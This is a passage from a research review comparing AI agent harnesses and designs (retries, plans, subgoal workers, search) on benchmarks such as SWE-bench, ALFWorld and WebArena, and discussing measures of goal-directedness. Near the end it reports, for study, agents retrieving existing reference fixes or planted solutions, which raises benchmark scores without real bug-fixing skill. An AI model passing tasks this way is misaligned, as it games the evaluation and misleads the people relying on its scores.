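*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 in all three. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) tested two other leading models on 53 tasks from SGLang, software that runs language models for many users.

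Tasks solved, in per cent:

| Model and tasks | mini-SWE-agent | Fuller programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 82.2 | Claude Code 80.7, OpenCode 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 391 other tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 93.1 | Claude Code 95.1, OpenCode 93.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, SWE-Serve | 75.5 | Claude Code 69.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-Serve | 75.5 | Codex 73.6 |

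The fuller programs have no consistent advantage. Liu and Han found an average difference of 0.2 percentage points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models and about 445 tasks, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Some models did much better in one program than another.

The gap seems to have been larger with older models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published SWE-bench Verified scores, in which the developer's own program beat mini-SWE-agent by 10.9 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.8 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Pro. However, the scores listed for the GPT-5 family still differ by 7.2 points, though they may come from different versions of the model. Gaps also tend to shrink as scores approach 100%.

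Weak evidence from one experiment suggests that written reasoning replaces some of the outer structure. When Liu and Han switched off the reasoning of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its success rate on the 45 hardest tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. The drop is only about five tasks, so it could be due to chance.

More reasoning also eventually yields little improvement. In *SWE-Serve*, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from high to maximum increased its success rate from 74% to 75% and its cost per task from $9.89 to $17.40.

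Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* advises developers to treat the parts of a program as assumptions about what Claude can't do alone, and to retest them as the model improves.

However, as Thangarajah and colleagues point out, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are all built on act-observe loops. The comparisons therefore show that extra tools and instructions add little for strong models on these tasks, but they don't test whether a tree search or a reset would help. The closest evidence comes from the small experiment with machine snapshots described earlier, in which plain retries did much better than a search.

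### What the program still supplies

Most of these comparisons involve repairing or extending existing software. The choice of harness can make a larger difference when an agent has to build a whole program. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ProgramBench, where an agent has to recreate a program by studying how the original behaves. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 7.3 points higher in OpenCode and 7.6 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent. On issue repair, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost the same in mini-SWE-agent (33.7%) and OpenCode (34.3%).

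All of these models ran with their reasoning mode off, so the fuller programs may have been compensating for its absence. Developers still build elaborate designs for long projects, though. Anthropic describes a multi-agent structure for building complete applications without human help, which it adopted after earlier prompts and designs had stopped bringing improvements. The structure was inspired by generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates examples and another judges them.

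A model also can't enlarge its own context. When Fan and colleagues limited the context to 32,000 tokens, Nemotron-3 550B solved 6.4% of SWE-bench Verified if the program stopped at the limit, and between 51% and 58% if the program shortened or summarised the history. With a 128,000-token limit, the gap was only 5 to 8 points.

Self-checking is another weak point. In *SWE-Serve*, hidden tests start the finished system and send it real requests. On the 19 tasks with such tests, 69.4% of the agents' solutions passed all the other tests, but only 45.9% passed everything. The agents could build and test the software themselves but still missed many of these faults. An outside check is useful because it doesn't depend on the model's mistaken choice of what to test.

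Resets also have to come from outside the model. In TreeFlex, the model decides where to go back to, but the program has to restore the files. A program also has to enforce any order of steps that must hold every time, such as getting a person's approval before a payment, because a model trained to ask may occasionally fail to do so, and a program can refuse to continue without approval. Arunkumar and colleagues describe developers adding explicit transitions, checkpoints and human approvals while models take over more of the reasoning.

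Skills trained into a model can also depend on the program used to train it. Thangarajah and colleagues tested an open model that solved 49.7% of SWE-bench Verified in its training program, but only 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. The untrained version dropped much less, from 25.2% to 14.0%. Replacing the outer program with a minimal loop would undo most of the gain from training for a model like this.

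### What a diagram can no longer show

In 2022, a diagram of an agent roughly showed how far ahead it planned. A plain loop prompted the model for one action at a time, and any longer-range planning depended on a few short thoughts. Now agents with the same diagram can plan very differently. Thangarajah and colleagues changed how a model worked through its tasks without changing the program around it. An agent may also search less than its diagram suggests. TreeFlex has a search tree, but after training, about 88% of its coding runs never returned to an earlier state.

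A diagram still shows what the program enforces, such as a reset, an independent test or a fixed order of steps. Measuring lookahead requires an experiment, such as changing the lamp's location in the mug task. Repeating the experiment with the model's reasoning switched off would show whether the agent needs written reasoning to look ahead. If it still walks to the right desk, it is looking ahead in a way that an observer can't read.

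## The designs compared on the same models and tasks

Most of the designs described so far beat a simpler one in experiments run by the people who proposed them. Those experiments differ in models, prompts and budgets, so their scores are weak evidence of which design works best. A few studies have run several designs on the same models and tasks.

A fair comparison gives every design the same model, tools and feedback, with the same number of attempts and steps per attempt. A stronger model or a clearer error message can affect results more than any change of design, and an agent with oracle feedback can keep trying until it succeeds. Even with these conditions matched, one design may use far more tokens than another, since a tree search also has to score states and write reflections.

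Experimenters can rarely match all of these at once. For example, a design with a critic needs more model calls than one without. They can still give the simpler design the same budget for repeated attempts and test whether the design with the critic does better.

Retries also do less harm in a benchmark than in ordinary use, where an agent that repeats a payment after a timeout may pay twice. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) records this as a failure even if the run passes the task's own test.

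### Simple retries against complex coding agents

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran three coding agents, Reflexion, LATS and LDB, on the 164 HumanEval problems. LDB looks for errors by following a program's execution step by step.

The researchers compared these agents with three simple baselines, all of which use the example tests in the problem description. If a program fails those tests, the retry baseline runs the same model again, for up to five tries in total. The second baseline does the same but makes the model's output more random on later tries. The third starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

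Average results over five runs, with GPT-4 as the model except where noted:

| Method | Problems solved, % | Total cost, $ |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 89.6 | 1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0 | 2.51 |
| Retry with increasing randomness | 93.2 | 2.45 |
| Cheap models first, GPT-4 last | 85.0 | 0.27 |
| Reflexion | 87.8 | 3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0 | 134.50 |
| LDB | 93.3 | 6.36 |

LDB and the retries with increasing randomness solved almost the same number of problems, but LDB cost more than twice as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as those retries and solved fewer problems. Reflexion and LATS scored slightly below a single answer from GPT-4. Kapoor and colleagues found much the same pattern with an earlier version of the model.

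For feedback, the baselines relied on the example tests, which are correct, while Reflexion and LATS also used tests written by the model, which may be wrong, so some of the gap may come from bad tests. HumanEval also leaves little room for improvement, since GPT-4 already solves all but about 17 problems with one answer each. The experiment shows that the published gains on this benchmark did not require reflection or tree search. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether these methods would help on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

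### Six designs with the same model

Oota and colleagues ran the broadest of the recent comparisons, with three models, four benchmarks and three runs of each combination. They gave every design the same tools, model settings and limit of 24 environment steps.

The simplest design is a plain ReAct loop. In the second, the model first writes a plan, which the program adds to the context of the same loop. The other four designs use the plan to control what happens next:

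- **Fixed plan:** the program hands the agent one subtask at a time and never changes the list.
- **Replanning:** the model may revise the remaining subtasks after each one.
- **Subgoals given to workers:** the model divides the task into subgoals and, where necessary, divides those again. Separate model calls, the workers, each carry out a small part, and later subgoals can use the results of earlier ones.
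- **Search:** a form of best-of-k, in which a judge picks among complete runs of several different plans.

Success rates, in per cent:

| Design | ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | WebArena, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | 44.0 | 53.5 | 11.2 | 38.4 | 45.5 |
| ReAct loop with a plan | 48.0 | 54.0 | 15.3 | 36.0 | 47.2 |
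| Fixed plan | 55.6 | 55.0 | 51.5 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Replanning | 63.3 | 66.2 | 55.0 | 39.5 | 38.9 |
| Subgoals given to workers | 84.0 | 71.4 | 60.0 | 44.2 | 53.7 |
| Search | 91.8 | 79.6 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 58.0 |

On ALFWorld, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B, each design did better than the one in the row above it, but this order doesn't hold in the other columns. With Gemma, search did worse than a fixed plan. On WebArena, both the fixed plan and replanning did worse than the plain loop. On SWE-bench, the best and worst designs were only 8 percentage points apart.

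Giving subgoals to workers was the most dependable improvement. It beat the plain loop with all three models on ALFWorld, SWE-bench and WebArena. But it did worse than the loop with two of the three models on Mind2Web, a set of 1,341 website tasks of which no design solved more than 15%.

The fixed plan here is much more flexible than the fixed plans of 2022. If a subtask is to find a mug, for example, the location might be left open, so the agent can look around and try several places. It is also instructed to ignore a subtask that doesn't fit what it finds. Each subtask is therefore a small act-observe loop, and the program fixes only the order in which the agent receives the subtasks, so the good results on ALFWorld don't show that an agent can do without observations.

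### Why a plan in the context has little effect

Adding a plan to the loop's context raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate on ALFWorld by only 4 points and lowered it slightly on SWE-bench. A language model judge gave these plans an average of 2.84 out of 3, higher than the 2.53 it gave the plans used in search, even though the search plans led to far more successes.

The agent often didn't follow the plan. Oota and colleagues checked whether each run completed the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent did so in 27% of runs on ALFWorld, 25% on SWE-bench, 45% on Mind2Web and 68% on WebArena. It followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, it followed 37% of plans with four or five steps and 21% of those with six or seven. These figures are approximate, since two people who checked 100 runs by hand agreed on only 71 of them.

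This is unsurprising given the design of the loop. After every observation, the program prompts the model for an action, and the model can choose any action. The plan is only text near the start of a growing context, and the program doesn't record which step the agent has reached or detect skipped steps.

In one run, the plan was to heat a tomato in the microwave and then put it in the garbage can. The agent found the tomato and reached the microwave with its fifth action. It spent the next fifteen actions opening, closing, using and examining the microwave, and taking the tomato out again. It never went to the garbage can, although that step was in its context the whole time. A program that hands out subtasks would have ended the heating step after a limited number of actions and started the next one, which may be one reason designs with such a program do better.

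However, an agent can solve a task without finishing its plan. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the subgoal design solved 84% of ALFWorld tasks but finished every part of its plan in only 37% of runs. Its plans averaged 13 parts, for tasks that a person can usually complete in four to nine actions.

An instruction in the prompt can provide some of the missing structure. Jung and Jung started with an agent that compares its current state with the final goal before every action. With Llama 3.1 8B, it solved 25.6% of 211 tasks on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments. Adding a plan of four subgoals to the context raised this to 27.5%, or about four more tasks. Also telling the agent to name its current subgoal and compare its state with that subgoal raised the figure to 33.6%, or about thirteen more tasks.

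### Search against repeated attempts

The search design makes about three attempts at each task, so its advantage over a single loop could come from the extra attempts. Oota and colleagues therefore compared it with three runs of a plain loop, with the same kind of judge choosing among them. The "any success" column shows what a perfect judge would have achieved.

Success rates, in per cent:

| Benchmark and model | One loop | Three loops, judge picks | Three loops, any success | Search |
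|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0 | 52.6 | 60.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 41.0 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 30.4 | 38.1 | 29.6 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 58.0 |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6-35B | 33.2 | 38.6 | 54.8 | 57.7 |

On ALFWorld, repetition explains only a small part of the gain with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A judge can only pick a successful run if there is one, so at least one search run must have succeeded in 91.8% of tasks. Three plain loops produced a success in only 60.0%. The search made slightly more attempts, 3.3 on average, but the difference is far too small to explain the gap.

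The loops seem to have failed repeatedly on the same tasks. If their failures had been unrelated, three attempts with a success rate of 44% would have included at least one success in

1 − (1 − 0.44)³ ≈ 0.82

or 82% of tasks, well above the actual 60%. The search prompt asks for plans that really differ, for example in where they expect to find an object. In the mug task, one plan might start with the desks and another with the drawers. Suppose each run succeeded 48% of the time, like the loop with a plan, and failures were unrelated. Three runs would then include a success in 86% of tasks. Variety could therefore account for much of the gain, but the individual runs were probably better as well. Testing one search run on its own would show by how much.

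On SWE-bench, search did no better than three judged loops with either model. One likely reason is that neither the agent nor the judge could check whether a change to the code worked, because Oota and colleagues blocked the agents from running tests. In ALFWorld, by contrast, the agent can see when it has completed the task, and the judge can read this in the record of the run. With three loops on SWE-bench, a perfect judge would have raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 38.4% to 51.3%, but the actual judge achieved only a fifth of that gain.

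Repetition also helps the stronger designs. Oota and colleagues report that three runs of the subgoal design solved 96.3% of ALFWorld tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. This is not directly comparable with the 91.8% for search, where a judge had to choose. The 96.3% is also uncertain, because their table of retries gives the same figure for two runs of search. The Qwen figure has the same problem.

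Retries also explain the apparent benefit of matching the design to the task. Someone who knew in advance which of the four plan-based designs would solve each ALFWorld task could reach 95.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but this takes the best of four attempts. Running search three times and counting any success gives 97.8%.

The models were poor at choosing a design for each task. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the choice on ALFWorld, it solved 72.1% of tasks, far fewer than if it had always used search. Randomly reassigning its choices among the tasks would have worked about as well. Showing it examples of tasks and suitable designs helped, but it still did worse than with search alone.

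### Planning in advance against acting step by step

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2026) used 50 tasks with exact rules, ten of which are impossible to solve. The tasks involve stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms, delivering packages, assigning internet traffic to servers and placing hospital patients in beds. The model reads a description in ordinary language, and a program checks every action against a hidden formal version of the rules.

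Each model wrote a complete plan from the description in the offline setting. In the online setting, it took one action at a time and could query the current state at any point. An action that broke the rules, such as picking up a block with another on top of it, ended the attempt immediately.

Success on the 40 solvable tasks, in per cent, with average tokens per attempt:

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Tokens |
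|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline: plan at once | 57.5 | 12.5 | 45.0 | 25.0 | 1,500 |
| Offline: reason in writing, then plan | 77.5 | 27.5 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 4,300 |
| Offline: Tree of Thoughts | 42.5 | 17.5 | 35.0 | 15.0 | 32,300 |
| Online: ReAct | 40.0 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 12.5 | 25,600 |
| Online: Reflexion, one attempt | 35.0 | 7.5 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 28,700 |
| Online: ReAct with a critic | 35.0 | 0.0 | 32.5 | 10.0 | 45,100 |

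Every model did worse when acting than when planning in advance. This is surprising, because Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an acting agent need never do worse. The proof describes an agent that copies the offline planner:

1. The agent asks for the task overview, the objects, the permitted actions and the current state. These four queries provide everything in the offline description.
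2. Without taking any action yet, it works out the same plan that the offline planner would have written.
3. It carries out that plan one action at a time and then declares the task finished.

The environment starts in the same state and always responds to an action in the same way. If the plan is correct when checked before execution, every action in it will therefore be allowed and the last one will reach the goal. If the plan fails, the offline planner would have failed too.

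The only other condition is that the agent has enough calls. With c queries, a plan of n actions and one final declaration, it needs

c + n + 1 ≤ K

where K is the limit on calls. For a task whose shortest solution takes 10 actions, K is 30 and the copying agent needs 4 + 10 + 1 = 15. All the successful offline plans in the experiment were short enough.

The proof shows that the environment doesn't force acting agents to do worse, but a model in a ReAct loop may still not plan first. The loop prompted these models for one action at a time, and they mostly began to act before they had a complete plan.

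They also seldom checked the current state before acting. Only 7.3% of actions came after a fresh query, although the instructions advised the agent to check when unsure. About two thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks ended because the agent took an action that broke the rules. Failing to check can't be the whole explanation, however, because the offline planners couldn't check at all and still did better.

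The critic could not prevent these errors because it was the same model reading the same history, and it could not query the state either. Each action it rejected also used up some of the agent's limited calls, and the share of solvable tasks on which the agent ran out rose from 0.6% with ReAct to 15.0% with the critic.

Several features of the experiment put the acting agents at a disadvantage. A loop's main strength is that the agent can recover from a mistake, but here the first illegal action made the attempt fail. After a legal action, the agent received only an acknowledgement and did not automatically see the new state, as it would in ALFWorld. Reflexion could not retry a failed attempt and could write lessons only after badly formed commands, such as a misspelled object name, so this tested a different method from the one Shinn and colleagues proposed.

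The models are also old. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without long reasoning, since reasoning models may already do much of what these methods add. They ran each combination only once. Reflexion's deficit of 5 points with GPT-4o is a difference of two tasks, and a difference between online methods had to reach 22.5 points to count as significant. There is no evidence in these results that Reflexion or the critic helped, but either could have had a modest benefit or harm that the study didn't detect.

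Success rates varied more between models than between designs. The models' average success rates across the three online designs ranged from 5% to 37%, while the designs' averages across the models ranged from 19% to 23%.

### Recognising impossible tasks

The ten impossible tasks are small variations on solvable ones. In one, a package's destination city no longer has a truck. In another, a robot can never pick up a ball with either gripper. The agent succeeds by declaring that the task has no solution.

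The models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). Of these successes, 22 came from the 240 offline attempts and 10 from the 120 online attempts. Thirteen of the offline successes were on the single task with the unusable grippers. GPT-4o with ReAct recognised four of the ten tasks as impossible, and no model recognised any when it used a critic. Online agents that failed to recognise an impossible task usually continued until they broke a rule.

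The models made the opposite mistake, declaring a solvable task impossible, only once in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. They almost never gave up on either kind of task, rather than confusing the two in both directions.

When it reasoned in writing before planning, GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks but recognised only three of the ten impossible ones. This weakness would not show up on an ordinary benchmark, where every task has a solution. It matters for recovery because an agent that has lost its only route to the goal should stop and report it instead of using up its budget or breaking a rule.

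### Searching through plans without trying them

Tree of Thoughts lowered GPT-4o's success rate on the formal tasks from 57.5% to 42.5% and used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct plan. Jung and Jung's beam search over partial plans lowered success on ALFWorld and did not raise it on other tasks.

A single plan had a higher success rate than the beam search in all nine settings, which covered three models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a set of 20 text adventure games called Jericho. Some of the differences were tiny. With GPT-4o on ScienceWorld, the single plan scored 64.0% and the beam search 63.5%, a difference of one task, and the beam search earned slightly more partial credit on that benchmark. On Jericho, GPT-4o completed eight games with a single plan and five with the beam search.

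A smaller test might not have shown the difference. With GPT-4o on ALFWorld, the two planners scored the same on the 55 tasks that involved putting one object somewhere or cleaning it first. The largest gap was on tasks with two objects, where the single plan succeeded 76.5% of the time and the search 52.9%. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that developers can miss such differences when they save money by running only part of a benchmark.

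Jung and Jung trace the search's poor results to its scoring. The model scores each partial plan without information from the environment, mostly by checking whether the steps so far make sense together. A plan to melt something can score well at every stage with the step "change its state to liquid", which restates the goal without mentioning a source of heat. If all the candidates omit the heat source, choosing among them can't add it.

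The search tested by Oota and colleagues avoids this problem because it carries out each plan before judging it. If a plan has the wrong location for a mug, the failure shows when the plan is carried out, and the search can try another.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences in conditions explain much of the apparent conflict between the studies. Oota and colleagues found that planning helped a great deal in household tasks, while Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that acting agents did worse than planners and that extra components didn't help.

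In the formal tasks, the description contains everything the agent needs. Looking around can correct a mistaken belief, but it can't reveal anything a perfect planner couldn't work out from the description. Acting has the advantage in ALFWorld because an agent has to act to find out where an object, such as a mug, is.

The studies also start from different baselines, and a poorly equipped loop leaves much more room for a better design to improve results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 44.0% of ALFWorld tasks in the plain loop of Oota and colleagues. The older GPT-4o solved 80.6% in the loop of Jung and Jung, which allowed 30 steps instead of 24 and included worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4o reached 90.3% in a single attempt with subgoals, close to the 91.8% that DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached with search.

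The loop in the study by Oota and colleagues also discards the model's reasoning after each step, so any plan the model works out while reasoning is lost unless it appears in the visible record. This may make an external plan more useful than it would be for an agent that keeps its reasoning. It is only a partial explanation, since writing the plan into the context helped little.

The DeepSeek-V4-Flash results make it possible to separate some of the effects. The changes below are in percentage points. They can't be added together because they are measured from different designs.

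| Change | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts: one loop to three, with a judge | +8.6 | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| Feedback: replace the judge with the true result | +7.4 | +10.3 | +14.2 |
| Plan as text: add it to the loop's context | +4.0 | −2.4 | +1.7 |
| Structure: give subgoals to workers | +40.0 | +5.8 | +8.2 |
| Search instead of three judged loops | +39.2 | −1.0 | +12.8 |

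Extra attempts help little on SWE-bench and WebArena unless there is a reliable way to identify the good ones. On both benchmarks, true feedback adds more than the two extra judged attempts do. Structure helps on both and on ALFWorld, where its effect is about seven times as large as on SWE-bench.

The estimated effect of structure includes the effect of some extra computation, because the subgoal design calls the model more often and generally uses more tokens than the loop. Token use alone doesn't explain the ranking, since search used fewer tokens than the subgoal design on ALFWorld and solved more tasks. Three plain loops with a perfect judge also solved far fewer tasks there than one subgoal run. But restarting a loop three times is different from letting it continue three times as long. Running a single loop for more steps, with as many tokens as the subgoal design uses, would show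 how much of the 40-point gain comes from the subgoals and how much from having more time to finish.

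## Whether more success means more goal-directedness

Giving subgoals to separate workers nearly doubled DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate on ALFWorld, but that doesn't prove the agent became more goal-directed. Success depends both on how able an agent is and on how much of its ability it uses. For example, a strong chess player who barely looks at the board can still beat a beginner who thinks hard about every move.

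Some definitions of agency resemble the scales used so far. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) includes "goal persistence", which means adapting to obstacles while keeping the same goal. This combines recovery with variety of means. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires that a system be able to represent how actions lead to outcomes, which is closer to lookahead. Two other approaches quantify goal-directedness.

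### The use an agent makes of its abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They compare an agent's performance on a whole task with the performance its abilities would allow:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the agent's average score, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the best score possible with the agent's relevant abilities. A GD of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A value above 1 means the researchers misjudged the abilities. An agent can have a GD of 1 on a task it often fails, as long as it does as well as its abilities allow.

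Nobody can observe R* directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it from subtasks. In their Information Gathering task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one any number of times, but the readings have a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. A simulation adds the errors from that test to the true heights, picks the two blocks that seem tallest and records the height of the tower. The average height over 10,000 simulations is the estimate of R*.

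There are three other tasks. In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. In Plan and Execute, it also has to build the towers, while the program replaces about 20% of its actions with random ones and adds irrelevant Wikipedia text to about 20% of the replies. In the Combined task, the model also has to measure the blocks. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks.

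Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The gap was clearest when the models measured blocks, since every model took significantly fewer readings per block when it had to build something afterwards. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it took no more and built a poor pair of towers.

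The models also ranked differently on goal-directedness (GD) than on success. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD scores on it because they did about as well as their subtask results predicted. GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly when given only that subtask, but it did no better than the other models on the full task, so its GD was lower.

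Long contexts could have caused some of the shortfall, since models often do worse as the context grows. To check this, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models complete the subtasks one after another in a single context. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so context length does not fully explain the shortfall.

The models ranked in roughly the same order by GD across the four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower fell down and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model, although all the tests involved blocks.

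Encouragement had a weak effect. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. It did better on Information Gathering when encouraged and worse when discouraged, especially with five blocks. Even when encouraged, it fell far short of its predicted score. This test covered only one model and one task, but Nahum, Sklar and colleagues found a similar imbalance in five older models (*Motivation in Large Language Models*, 2026). Telling a model that its effort was pointless reliably reduced its effort and performance, while promises of money and other encouragement had mixed effects.

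The weak point of GD is the estimate of R*. If a model is also careless in the subtasks, R* will be too low and GD too high. A model that doesn't see how the subtasks fit together will seem to lack goal-directedness when it lacks planning ability. Everitt and colleagues found in the logs that the models nearly always had the right approach. On three of the tasks, though, the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

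GD also covers only the goal in the prompt. If a model learned during training to finish quickly, it may skip measurements because it is pursuing speed rather than the prompt's goal.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision it is

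MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

where s is the situation, a is the action the agent takes, n is the number of available actions and E is the average over the agent's actual behaviour. The prediction π_β gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), so β sets how strongly the imagined agent prefers better outcomes. MEG is the improvement in prediction over assuming that the agent acts at random. For a series of decisions, the improvements add up.

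In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, setting β to ln 2 gives exactly this behaviour. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

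A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. MEG is zero for any outcome the agent can't influence, and it tends to be lower for easy goals. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the MEG of the best policy fell, because many policies would now reach the target and success was weaker evidence of aiming at it. By the same reasoning, a near-perfect score on an easy benchmark is poor evidence of goal-directedness.

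Unlike GD, MEG does not adjust for an agent's ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may do everything it can to find the cheese and still score near zero. Everitt and colleagues developed GD partly to correct this problem in earlier measures.

### Two ways to double success

To see how the two measures work, suppose an agent has to answer a question by choosing the right one of five documents and reading a figure from it. When choosing is its only job, it compares all five documents and is right 80% of the time. In the full task, it settles for the first plausible document and is right 40% of the time. It reads the figure correctly from the right document half the time. The agent therefore answers 20% of the questions correctly (0.4 × 0.5), although its abilities would allow 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Choosing a document at random would give 10%.

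A wrapper, meaning an addition to the program around the model, could double the agent's success rate to 40% in two ways. It could add a reading tool that always extracts the right figure (0.4 × 1), or a step that makes the agent compare all five documents before choosing (0.8 × 0.5).

| Invented case | Right document chosen | Success, R | Abilities allow, R* | Random choice, R₀ | GD | MEG of document choice |
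|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 40% | 20% | 40% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| With reading tool | 40% | 40% | 80% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| With comparison step | 80% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The MEG column assumes that wrong choices fall evenly on the other four documents. For the original agent, MEG is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.15/0.2) ≈ 0.10.

The reading tool and the comparison step each double success, but only the comparison step changes GD and MEG, raising both. The two measures differ for a weaker agent that finds the right document only 40% of the time, even when that is its whole job. Its GD is 1 because it is doing all it can, but its MEG is still 0.10. If a better search engine raised its rate to 80%, whether or not finding the document was its whole job, its MEG would rise to 0.83 and its GD would stay at 1.

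Real designs can combine both effects, and success rates alone can't separate them. Giving subgoals to workers may resemble the comparison step, because each worker gets one small job. Everitt and colleagues found that models measured more carefully when measuring was their only job. A tool for running tests is more like the reading tool, since it provides information the agent could not otherwise get.

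Success can rise while agents make less use of what they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In 97.5% of AppWorld runs, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that returns the solution, but it used the command in only 0.5% of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, giving agents a file-editing tool as well as the command line raised their success in every configuration, but agents that had found the planted solution became less likely to open or run it.

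Whether ignoring the solution shows a lack of goal-directedness depends on the goal. Ignoring it wastes a resource if the agent only has to pass the tests, but may be right if the agent is supposed to do the work itself. The agents don't seem to have ignored it deliberately, since their reasoning usually did not mention it. The same question arises at higher reasoning effort, where *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that agents retrieve existing reference fixes more often. This can raise their success without making them any better at fixing bugs.

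### Failures that fit a mistaken map

A failed attempt may come from a false belief about the environment. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such beliefs inside GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model. The model was shown a whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The researchers compared its moves with the shortest routes on grids that ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest.

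Arghal and colleagues then rotated or mirrored the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes made no significant difference, so the agent was not relying on a habit such as moving right. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal.

The key also attracted the agent when the door had been removed and the key was useless. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. The success rate alone would not have shown this competing tendency.

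To study the agent's beliefs, Arghal and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the model's internal activity what the model represented at each position, such as a wall, the agent or the goal. The classifier was right for about 70% of the squares. They then worked out the best moves on the map decoded by the classifier. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. Many apparent failures therefore look like sensible moves by an agent that is mistaken about where things are.

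This evidence is limited, partly because some wrong moves would match a faulty map by chance, as there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%). Changing the internal activity in a single layer of the model did not change its moves, so Arghal and colleagues have not established that the decoded map causes the agent's moves.

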